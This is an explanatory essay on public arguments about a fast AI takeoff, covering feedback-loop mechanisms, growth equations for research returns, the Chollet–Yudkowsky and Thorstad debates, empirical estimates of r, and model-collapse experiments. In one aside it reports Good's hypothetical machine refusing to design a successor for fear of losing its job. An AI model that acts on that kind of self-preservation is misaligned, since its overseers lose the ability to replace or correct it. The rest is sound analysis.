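# Public arguments for and against a fast AI takeoff, and the mechanisms they address

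## The ways AI could speed up AI progress

A fast takeoff is a period in which AI progress that would have taken years happens in months or less. It is called an intelligence explosion when AI drives the acceleration by improving AI. People who do and don't expect one have argued publicly from very different evidence, including the historical record of scientific research, experiments on training data, the share of a company's code that its models write, and the time it takes to build a chip factory. Much of this evidence concerns one way AI could speed up AI progress, but people use it to draw conclusions about another way, or about all of them together.

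### Good's argument

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

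These premises don't determine how fast AI would improve. A machine could take ten years to design a successor one per cent better, and that successor could take another ten to add half a per cent more. Each would satisfy Good's description, but there would be no intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection in economic terms, arguing that even after AI can do all the research, progress need not accelerate if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

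Good also does not say what the machines would improve. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to consist largely of artificial neural circuits, and wrote of the later ones, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In an aside, Good considers a machine that declines to design a successor for fear of losing its job, and replies that it could still improve itself by acquiring new equipment, which would be a change of hardware. Elsewhere in the paper, a machine learns from experience under an instructor, much as a child does, so better teaching would count as well. In 1965 there was little reason to choose among these kinds of improvement. Today each has its own costs, delays and limits, so an argument about one may not apply to another.

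Later writers call the general process recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI, which then helps more. They disagree about how much of the work AI has to do before the term applies. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it even where humans still do almost everything, and even where the gains soon fizzle out. Others reserve it for research done entirely by AI.

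### How developers make a model

An AI model today is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the model performs well. In the first stage, pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust the model further, with examples of good answers or with problems that the model attempts and a program grades.

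Data is the material the model learns from. The algorithm is the design of the network and the procedure that adjusts its weights. Specialised chips do the arithmetic, and compute is the amount of arithmetic they can do. Researchers and engineers think of possible changes, try them on smaller models, and use the results to decide what goes into the next large training run.

Besides the chips for that final run, developers need experiment compute to try out ideas and inference compute to run finished models. A company that uses its models as researchers needs inference compute for that work as well as for serving customers.

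Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, and better algorithms usually reduce that amount. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match the predictions of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A factor of 700 is between nine and ten doublings of efficiency.

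### Four mechanisms

AI can contribute at each of these points, so there are four mechanisms. The turn times below draw on *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. Many of the obstacles come from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper whose authors include researchers from universities and leading AI companies.

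| Mechanism | What improves | Who or what improves it | How long one turn takes | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The text, problems and worked examples a model learns from | Models that write, select or solve training material, and programs that check it | About three months with a full training run; much less with post-training alone | Errors that build up; subjects where checking is slow or costly |
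| Algorithms | The capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute | Human researchers with AI tools, or AI systems on their own | The same as for data | Ideas that get harder to find; too little experiment compute |
| Automated researchers | The amount and quality of research work | Better data, algorithms and chips, which make the researchers more able or more numerous | Almost no time to put a finished model to work; months to train the next one | Research tasks that AI cannot do; too little inference compute |
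| Hardware design | The compute each chip delivers | AI doing the design work of chip companies and their suppliers | Many months, to fit new technology into factories and print a stock of chips | Slow physical tests; manufacturing delays; physical limits |

Three of these four, data, algorithms and hardware, are parts of AI development that can be improved, while automated researchers are a way of improving them. Automated researchers, however many a company ran, would speed up AI progress only if they produced better data, algorithms or chips. AI can also improve data or chips without being able to plan a research project. For example, a model can write practice problems for its successor, and a narrow program can arrange components on a chip.

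The claim that AI will automate AI research is about who does the work. Predicting the speed of progress also requires a claim about what that work yields. Chan and colleagues describe both parts as a loop, in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce and the workforce produces better AI systems that enlarge it again.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

Forethought sorts the loops differently, by the part of the industry each involves. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data, post-training and anything else that makes AI better without adding compute. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the design and research work of companies such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds machines the factories depend on. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do everything from mining the raw materials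 to building and running the factories.

Data and algorithms belong to the software loop, and hardware design belongs to the chip technology loop. Automated researchers supply the labour in the software loop and, once AI can do the work of semiconductor engineers, in the chip technology loop too. None of the four mechanisms corresponds to the chip production loop, because that loop increases the number of chips without changing their design. Chip production also needs physical labour in addition to the work of automated researchers.

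Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first, then chip technology, then chip production. Software work is entirely digital, and AI companies have direct access to records of how their own staff do it. Chip engineers work outside those companies, often pass their knowledge from master to apprentice, and have to test their designs in the physical world. Building factories requires advanced robots, and robotics has moved slowly. The delays also get longer in that order, from months to train a model to years to build a factory.

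The loops also add up, since the earlier ones keep running after the later ones begin. Forethought therefore distinguishes a software intelligence explosion, an AI-technology explosion that needs both software and chip technology, and a full-stack explosion that needs all three loops. A software explosion could start most suddenly. A full-stack explosion would start most slowly, but Forethought thinks it is the most likely to accelerate eventually. Leaving aside regulation and other human obstacles, Forethought puts the chance at about 90%, compared with about 50% for software alone, though it calls these numbers very rough. It ranks the full-stack explosion higher because doubling the number of robots doubles how many new robots they can build, while doubling the number of researchers may not double the number of ideas they find.

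A proof that software progress must slow down would rule out the first kind of explosion but not the other two. It would still matter a great deal for timing, because the other two depend on factories.

### A model of the software loop

Whether a loop speeds up or dies away depends on how much each round of improvement adds to the next. Economists have a standard equation for this, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technology in general. Ord sets out how recent authors apply it to AI. Let A stand for algorithmic efficiency and L for the amount of research labour. Then

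growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

The constant δ (delta) sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) captures what economists call stepping on toes, where researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by about 52%. The exponent β (beta) captures fishing out, the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. With β = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by about 24% if the number of researchers stays the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up, such as removing duplicate text from data collected on the web.

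With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes the growth rate fall as efficiency rises. Historically, fields have kept up their pace by hiring. The software loop replaces hiring with computation. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the compute available for running it, C, times the efficiency with which it runs:

L = C · A

Chan and colleagues estimate that such a workforce could be equivalent to 20 million researchers, within a factor of ten either way. By their estimate, OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. They divide that by 500,000, which is roughly how many tokens models produced on tasks of up to eight hours in one test of AI research ability. The calculation assumes that a model as good as an expert would cost no more to run than current models.

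Putting C · A in place of L gives

growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

and, with compute held fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). A doubling of efficiency now has two effects. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it uses up ideas, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). The larger exponent wins.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth takes about three and a half months. If instead λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes about three and a half years. Progress accelerates only in the first case, even though AI does all the research and the feedback loop exists in both.

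The ratio of the two exponents is the returns to research effort:

r = λ / β

The parameter r is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 1.5, doubling effort yields one and a half doublings of efficiency, which is more than enough to support the next doubling of effort. If r is about 0.67, each round yields less than the next one requires. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate. Several published estimates of r have uncertainty ranges that include values both above and below 1.

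Ord's paper defines r differently, as 1 + λ − β, which is the power of A in the equation for A's absolute rate of change. Under that definition, r is 1.2 and 0.8 in the two cases above, instead of 1.5 and 0.67. Acceleration begins above 1 under either definition, but a reader who applies one paper's value of r to the other's definition will misjudge the strength of the loop.

When r stays above 1, the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total, so in the first case an unlimited number of doublings would fit into less than eight years. Some authors, including Cunningham and colleagues, use the term "intelligence explosion" only for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. The equation may describe a period of rapid progress well and then fail as progress nears some limit, just as exponential growth stops describing a population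 once it becomes crowded.

### What the model leaves out

The equation covers only the case where automated researchers improve algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. It has no terms for a shortage of data, experiment compute, or the time needed to train each new model, and it excludes better hardware by holding C fixed.

Chan and colleagues distinguish two readings of A in the software loop. If A measures how efficiently a model runs, doubling it lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers, and L = C · A follows directly. If A measures how efficiently developers can train a model, doubling it yields a more capable model but no extra copies, so the equation holds only if the gain in ability adds exactly as much research labour as doubling the number of researchers. Chan and colleagues call that assumption potentially questionable, but existing estimates of r for AI research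 use training efficiency. Ord goes further and calls the simple model one of an efficiency explosion or labour explosion, because nothing in it becomes more intelligent.

Tadepalli objects that the model lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. The model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and splits AI progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. The tasks depend on each other, so the ones only humans can do limit overall progress.

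Progress then has to pass two tests, one for each kind of improvement:

λη / β > 1 and λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

When the general level of AI technology rises by one per cent, research output per unit of compute rises by η per cent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ per cent. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. When η equals 1, the first test is again the condition r > 1. The second test is new, and passing one can't make up for failing the other. If a model lacks a necessary skill, its copies may need less compute, but research is eventually held up by tasks that only humans can do. If a model has every skill but efficiency doesn't improve, the same chips are spread over more tasks.

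This describes research better than the simple equation does, but it also omits training and experiment compute. The simple equation is still useful because it has few enough parts that readers can see which ones a given argument would change.

### Matching a premise to a link

An argument about takeoff contains a mismatch when its evidence is about one mechanism but its conclusion depends on another. A reader can find one by assuming the premise is true and asking which link of which feedback loop it would weaken or strengthen.

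Cunningham and colleagues draw AI progress as a diagram of arrows, each running from an input to what it helps produce. The strength of an arrow is an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by one per cent. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives the strength of that loop. Progress in efficiency accelerates if the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1, the same threshold as before.

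In the simple model, efficiency affects its own further growth in two ways. The direct effect, through the ideas that earlier work has used up or opened, has strength 1 − β. The other effect is through labour, because efficiency raises the number of automated researchers one for one, and the researchers raise the output of new ideas with strength λ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the total is 0.6 + (1 × 0.6) = 1.2, and progress accelerates.

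Suppose someone shows that doubling efficiency adds only 41% to useful research labour, perhaps because many of the extra copies sit idle waiting for experiments to finish. The link from efficiency to labour falls from 1 to 0.5, and the total falls to 0.6 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.9. Software progress then no longer accelerates, so this is a relevant argument against a software-driven takeoff. Suppose instead that someone shows that robots will be unable to build chip factories for twenty years. The total stays at 1.2, because the software loop doesn't include chip factories. This premise weakens the chip production loop and the case for a full-stack explosion. Using it against every kind of fast takeoff is a mismatch unless the speaker also shows that software progress cannot continue without more chips.

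Arguments on the other side can go wrong in the same way. If a model beats every human at a mathematics contest, that ability strengthens the software loop only to the extent that AI research consists of similar work. Showing how much of it does requires separate evidence. The conclusion may still be true in both examples, but the speaker's evidence does not support it.

Some arguments about one mechanism also apply to another because the two share an input. Compute is the clearest example. Training runs, experiments and automated researchers all need chips, so a shortage can slow the search for algorithms and shrink the automated workforce doing it. Better chip designs have the opposite effect because they raise C, which the simple model holds fixed. Data can also be a shared input. A model that lacks good training material on some part of research will do that part poorly as an automated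 researcher, which slows progress on algorithms. Anyone making such an argument has to identify the shared input and show that it is scarce enough to matter.

Feedback loops can also strengthen each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the combined strength of these loops overcomes diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating only 5% elsewhere leads to infinite growth within six years. Showing that each loop is too weak to cause a fast takeoff on its own therefore doesn't rule one out, because the loops may be strong enough together.

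## Chollet and Thorstad: the argument from diminishing returns

A common objection to a fast takeoff is that AI gets harder to improve as it gets better, so even very capable machines would make slow progress. François Chollet, creator of the deep-learning library Keras, argued this in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The philosopher David Thorstad made a more technical case in 2024. Chollet mostly considers what a single mind can do, while Thorstad considers how long improvement can keep accelerating. Whether either argument rules out a software-driven takeoff depends on r, the returns to research effort, which several groups have tried to measure.

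### Chollet's premises and Yudkowsky's replies

Chollet argued against the idea of a "seed AI", a program slightly better than people at general problem-solving that would start the chain of ever better designs Good described. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 and founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017).

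Chollet's premise is that intelligence is always specific to a situation. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method can beat random chance across all possible problems. He argues that a human brain is specialised for being human and might not survive for long in an octopus's body, and that children who grow up without human company don't develop ordinary human intelligence. He concludes that improving a brain without also changing its body and surroundings would achieve as little as speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory.

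Yudkowsky replies that the theorem includes problems with no pattern in them, while the real world is full of patterns, which let some methods work far more widely than others. For example, a rule that always gives a coin a 73% chance of heads works well only for coins with that bias. A rule that learns from past flips soon does nearly as well on those coins and also works on others. He grants that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but the amount may be small. AlphaGo Zero surpassed everything people had learned about Go after three days of playing against itself.

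Chollet's next premise is that individual brains achieve little without a civilisation. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have had no writing and few intellectual challenges, and most of what makes people capable today is in books, tools and institutions. He argues that if the brain were the limiting factor, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, which they don't. Yudkowsky answers that human brains differ very little from one another. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average, or ten thousand times faster. He adds that the same reasoning, applied to the cleverest chimpanzees, would lead to the false conclusion that no human could walk on the Moon.

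Chollet points out that no human has designed a mind greater than their own. He argues that civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and that this AI will be able to design its own superior "no more than any of us can". This assumes a general rule that a single agent can't get much further on a problem than civilisation has. Yudkowsky notes that chess and Go programs already break this rule. He also recalls a game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves online, which suggests that people pool their intelligence inefficiently.

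Chollet's last premise concerns science, which supplies its own tools and is perhaps the closest thing to a self-improving AI that anyone can observe. He argues that its progress hasn't exploded, since physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, even though the resources going into science grew exponentially. Researchers need ever longer training and work in ever narrower fields, and when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. Yudkowsky broadly accepts this description of recent science but blames bureaucracy and human limitations, such as the need for every new scientist to learn from scratch, when a machine could copy what another has learned. He also objects that the world economy, which contains the same kind of feedback, has grown exponentially. He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster while their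 computers stayed the same, progress might speed up only fiftyfold, which would still be very fast.

### From a single mind to a workforce

Most of this exchange is about one mind rewriting itself, but an AI company that automated its research would run millions of AI researchers, who would share papers, code, computers and experimental results. If Chollet is right that intelligence is mostly collective and depends on good tools, these researchers would have both colleagues and tools. It also wouldn't matter that no individual has designed a mind greater than their own, because AI companies with a few thousand research staff already produce better models every year. Automated researchers would only have to do the same work faster or in greater numbers.

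The premise about situations could still matter if automated researchers need experience that written records don't contain, because their training data would then limit them. This argument is separate from the one about diminishing returns and needs its own evidence.

Chollet's premise about science does apply to the automated workforce. If each advance takes more effort than the last, that is true whether people or machines do the research. The growth equation represents this effect, called fishing out, with the exponent β. Yudkowsky points out that machines can copy knowledge, which would remove one cause of the slowdown, the years people spend learning what others already know. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, accepts that machines would have this advantage but replies that the main cause is the problems themselves, because the easier ones get solved first.

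### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeded ours by several orders of magnitude. He examines the growth assumptions behind two well-known arguments that it would.

The philosopher David Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% better than its designers would then design a successor at least 10% better than itself, and so on without slowing. In support, Chalmers argues that a fairly small difference in ability separated Alan Turing, who could design a computer, from an average person, who could not. Thorstad objects that Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had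 not yet been made, so this one example can't show that returns won't diminish over many rounds of improvement. Thorstad also objects that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom models the speed at which intelligence grows as the design effort going into a system divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort that one more unit of intelligence requires. In one version of the model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom assumes here that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that a system twice as intelligent takes half as much effort to improve by another unit. He derives this assumption from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number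 of transistors on a chip, by supposing that a roughly constant research effort produced the doubling. Thorstad correctly objects that the effort was far from constant.

He adds five general reasons for doubt. Extraordinary growth claims need extraordinary evidence. Ideas get harder to find. A single component that is hard to improve can limit the whole system: if nine tenths of an algorithm's steps become almost instant and the rest don't change, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Transistors are nearing the size of atoms, and chips overheat. Finally, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

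The point about transistors concerns hardware, so it weakens the chip technology loop but doesn't affect a software loop that runs on existing chips. The point about linear gains depends on the scale used to measure them. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each equal gain in rating multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor. In *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to measure the returns to research, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) warn that it is often unclear whether a measure of progress, its logarithm or its exponential belongs in the growth equation. A takeoff depends on how much useful research a model can do, which a chess rating doesn't measure.

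That leaves the claim that ideas get harder to find, for which there is a great deal of evidence.

### What happened to research on chips

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of people working on it. For semiconductors, they added up the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers and divided the total by the wage of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, a growth rate of around 35% a year. The effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. Depending on which spending counts as relevant, the industry-wide fall is between 8-fold and 26-fold.

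They found the same pattern in crop yields, medicine and most of the companies they examined. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. This research is better evidence for Chollet's premise than his own comparison of two half-centuries of physics, because it measures both research effort and its results.

Diminishing returns would not necessarily slow a technology that did its own research. In the software loop, doubling efficiency would double the workforce, whereas doubling transistor density did not by itself double the number of chip engineers. Thorstad says in a footnote that his claim is about what a fixed amount of research input achieves, and that he is not predicting how much input AI would supply. The argument for a software intelligence explosion relies on a faster-growing supply of research.

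Over those 43 years, chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled a little more than four times. That makes r about 5, assuming that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast (λ = 1). The table applies the same calculation to several β values that Bloom and colleagues report. Its last column assumes that the workforce had doubled each time the technology did.

| What improves | β | r, if λ = 1 | Growth rate after one doubling, relative to before |
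|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 5 | 1.74 times |
| Sales of US listed firms | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.93 times |
| Productivity of the US economy | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.19 times |
| Corn yields | 7.2 | 0.14 | 0.01 times |

Research productivity falls in every row, but the larger workforce more than makes up for the fall only in the top row. Thorstad's main example of diminishing returns is therefore the case where they are weakest. It also does little to weaken Bostrom's model. If constant effort produced constant growth, β would be 0 and each doubling would take half as long as the one before. With β at 0.2, each would take 57% as long, which is still a sharp acceleration. Thorstad concludes that Bostrom's model, once corrected, would not yield even exponential growth, but this depends on his other claim, that intelligence lags far behind hardware.

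The value of 5 is not a reason to expect an explosion in AI software either, because that depends on r for AI research. Bloom and colleagues measured spending, which pays for equipment as well as people, and Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when only labour increases. Chips and algorithms are also different technologies, and the table shows that β can vary widely between fields.

### Estimates of r for AI research

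Erdil and colleagues describe several ways to estimate it. The simplest, which Bloom and colleagues used, divides the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of the effort. This works if the field has settled into steady growth. If it hasn't, a statistical model can fit λ and β to the whole history and allow for uneven progress. Stockfish, a free chess program whose efficiency Erdil and colleagues tracked from 2013 to 2024, improved in small steps until 2020, then improved sharply when its developers added a neural network.

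They estimate r at 0.825 for computer chess, which is below the threshold. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, summarises their results across several kinds of software as an r of about 1.25.

The uncertainty comes mostly from measuring research effort. For a chess program, the relevant researchers might be the few people who work on the best programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field the narrow group grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in effort means a lower r for the same progress. Erdil and colleagues also report that, in many cases, no measure of effort fits the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect (λ = 0). That assumption is absurd, but the data can't rule it out, so they are too weak to give a precise estimate of r.

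Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, reviewed the evidence and concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Eth and Davidson accept Thorstad's premise that ideas get harder to find, but they reach the opposite conclusion because they count the growth of the research workforce. Cunningham and colleagues interpret both this work and the estimates by Erdil and colleagues as implying that algorithmic progress would slow down if the number of human researchers stayed fixed and AI gave no help.

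Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of papers published in a field each year, and progress by existing estimates of how fast training had become more efficient. From these they inferred r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. For language models, the true value has a 90% probability of lying between 1.07 and 3.21. The 90% ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values well below 1.

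Ho and Whitfill list many problems with their own figures. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" in today's language models, which owe much to work on computer vision. They had only an average rate of progress, so they had to assume it was constant. When they replaced paper counts with OpenAI's spending on compute and its staff numbers from 2022 to 2025, they found that research inputs had grown slightly faster than efficiency, which puts r just below 1. A shortage of compute can also stop the loop, even where ideas are plentiful. If experiments need computing power that doesn't grow, only about a third of the estimated returns remain, and all their estimates fall below the threshold.

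Other errors bias the estimates in both directions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that some earlier analyses assumed software progress was slower than it was, which made an explosion look less likely. The same analyses also ignored that some of the best algorithmic ideas pay off only in very large training runs. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Compute grew quickly throughout the period that the data cover, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from more chips. If so, r would be lower with a fixed number of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools that models use, and including them would raise r.

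Overall, the evidence makes it somewhat more likely than not that r is above 1 for AI research if compute isn't a limit, but this is far from proven.

### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen if Ho and Whitfill's central estimates were right and AI already did all the research. They average the estimates for the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The growth rate of efficiency (A) is then proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Efficiency has to double about 8.5 times for the growth rate to rise tenfold.

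For the length of the first doubling they take 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements now double training efficiency. Rounding up to nine doublings gives

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After about a year and a half, AI would be making as much progress every five weeks as it now makes in a year, and efficiency would have risen about 500-fold.

The calculation assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress, including limits on compute and data and the months a training run takes. It starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump when millions of automated researchers begin work. It also applies the growth equation at rates far outside the few per cent a year at which economists have tested it.

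A less obvious assumption is that λ is as high as 1.40. At that value, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of discovery by 2.6, as if they helped one another more than they got in one another's way. Research on other fields, which Erdil and colleagues review, finds that extra researchers add less and less. The size of λ matters because how sharply progress accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. *GATE* uses λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32, which gives an r of 1.25, not far below the 1.39 in the calculation by Chan and colleagues. With the *GATE* values in the same formula, a tenfold speed-up takes a little over six years instead of a year and a half, and efficiency has to rise more than a trillionfold along the way.

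Software may have limited room for improvement. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after full automation before it reached its limits. The path that Chan and colleagues describe uses fewer than three of these, while the slower path uses more than twelve. So two people who agree that r is above 1 can still disagree about whether takeoff would be fast.

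### What the argument has to show

To rule out a software-driven takeoff, an argument from diminishing returns has to show that r for AI research is below 1 at about the time AI takes over that research, or soon afterwards. Showing that each researcher achieves less than before is not enough, because every estimate of r already includes that decline. Showing that returns must eventually fall is not enough either. Chan and colleagues agree that r must drop below 1 at some point, since computation has physical limits. On their figures, a drop after three doublings of efficiency would prevent a tenfold speed-up, but a drop after twenty would come too late. A weaker version of the argument is that even if r is above 1, λ and β are so close together that the acceleration would take decades.

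Cunningham and colleagues make roughly the right kind of estimate for the present, when people still do much of the work. They measure AI capability with an index that combines many benchmarks. They calculate that if each one-point rise in the index made AI research at least 15% more productive, progress would keep accelerating without further growth in human labour or training compute. Their rough estimate is that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure is rising. This is evidence against the view that a self-sustaining acceleration has already begun, but it is little guide to what would happen after full automation.

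AI companies hold most of the data that could settle the question. Chan and colleagues write that researchers would need to know how those companies divide their research budgets between human staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers to estimate r properly.

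## Model collapse: the argument that AI cannot learn from its own output

People who argue from diminishing returns accept that AI can improve AI but question whether the gains would continue. A more basic objection is that a model can't get better by training on its own output, because errors build up and the output becomes less varied with each generation. Researchers call this degradation model collapse. It concerns the data mechanism, but people often cite it as proof that no kind of recursive self-improvement can work.

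In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (January 2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London gave the objection a mathematical form. He described a language model that learns more and more from its own output, and concluded that such a model undergoes "inevitably degenerative dynamics". The paper's full title adds that the Singularity, another name for a runaway intelligence explosion, is not near unless AI adopts a different method.

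In April the electronics hobbyists' website Hackaday covered the paper in *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning*, which dismissed self-training as "a fool's errand" and concluded that models need a constant supply of "external, human-generated data". A blog post titled "AI Cannot Self Improve and Math behind PROVES IT!" called recursive self-improvement mathematically impossible. In *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs*, Web Directions, which organises conferences for web developers, traced the claim from paper to headline and found that the blogger had left out the conditions under which Zenil's theorem holds.

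### How rare material disappears

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 descriptions of cats, and one of the cats is hairless. A model that learned the proportions perfectly would describe a hairless cat, on average, once in every thousand attempts. If it then wrote 1,000 new descriptions for its successor, the chance that none mentioned a hairless cat would be (1 − 1/1000)^1000, or about 37%. In that case the successor would never learn that hairless cats exist, and neither would any later model trained only on its predecessor's descriptions. Since a lost description can't come back, variety tends to fall until only one description is left.

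With perfect copying this would be slow. On average, the chance that two randomly chosen descriptions differ would take about 700 generations to halve. But real models don't copy perfectly, and *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two further sources of error. A model may be too simple for its data, such as a single bell curve fitted to measurements that cluster around two values. The training procedure may also fail to find the best version of the model. All three kinds of error can compound over the generations. In early collapse the model loses rare cases, and in late collapse its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

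Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They first trained it further on Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the 64 tokens following each block, and trained another copy on the results, repeating the process for several generations. When the later generations trained on none of the original text, they lost performance, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

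Shumailov and colleagues generated the text with beam search, which looks for likely continuations and so favours common phrases over rare ones. The output contained many repetitions. When they penalised the models for repeating themselves, later generations did even worse, so repetition alone didn't explain the decline.

This experiment addressed a different worry from Zenil's. Companies collect training text from the web, and Shumailov and colleagues wanted to know what would happen as more of that text came from AI. They warned against "indiscriminate" use of AI-generated text and recommended preserving access to human writing. In the experiment, they did not select the better outputs or check whether any were true.

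### Keeping the original data

The experiment also replaced most or all of the old data in every generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argued that it is more realistic to assume data accumulate, since the human text already on the web stays there when AI-generated text is added.

Researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size, and the next model was trained from scratch on either the new stories alone or all the stories so far. When new stories replaced the old ones, the models' errors on stories they had not seen rose from generation to generation. When the stories accumulated, errors stayed the same or fell at every model size tested. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original "real" stories, so the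 models trained on accumulated stories avoided collapse without any human-written stories in their training data.

Accumulation also gives later models more data, which could have explained the difference. To check, Gerstgrasser and colleagues let the replacement set grow at the same rate but filled it entirely with new synthetic stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the amount of data does not fully explain the benefit of keeping the original stories.

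Results were similar for a model that generates the shapes of molecules. A model that generates faces did less well. Even when data accumulated, its errors rose slowly and it stopped producing details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment, with a different image model and much less data, in which quality fell quickly despite accumulation.

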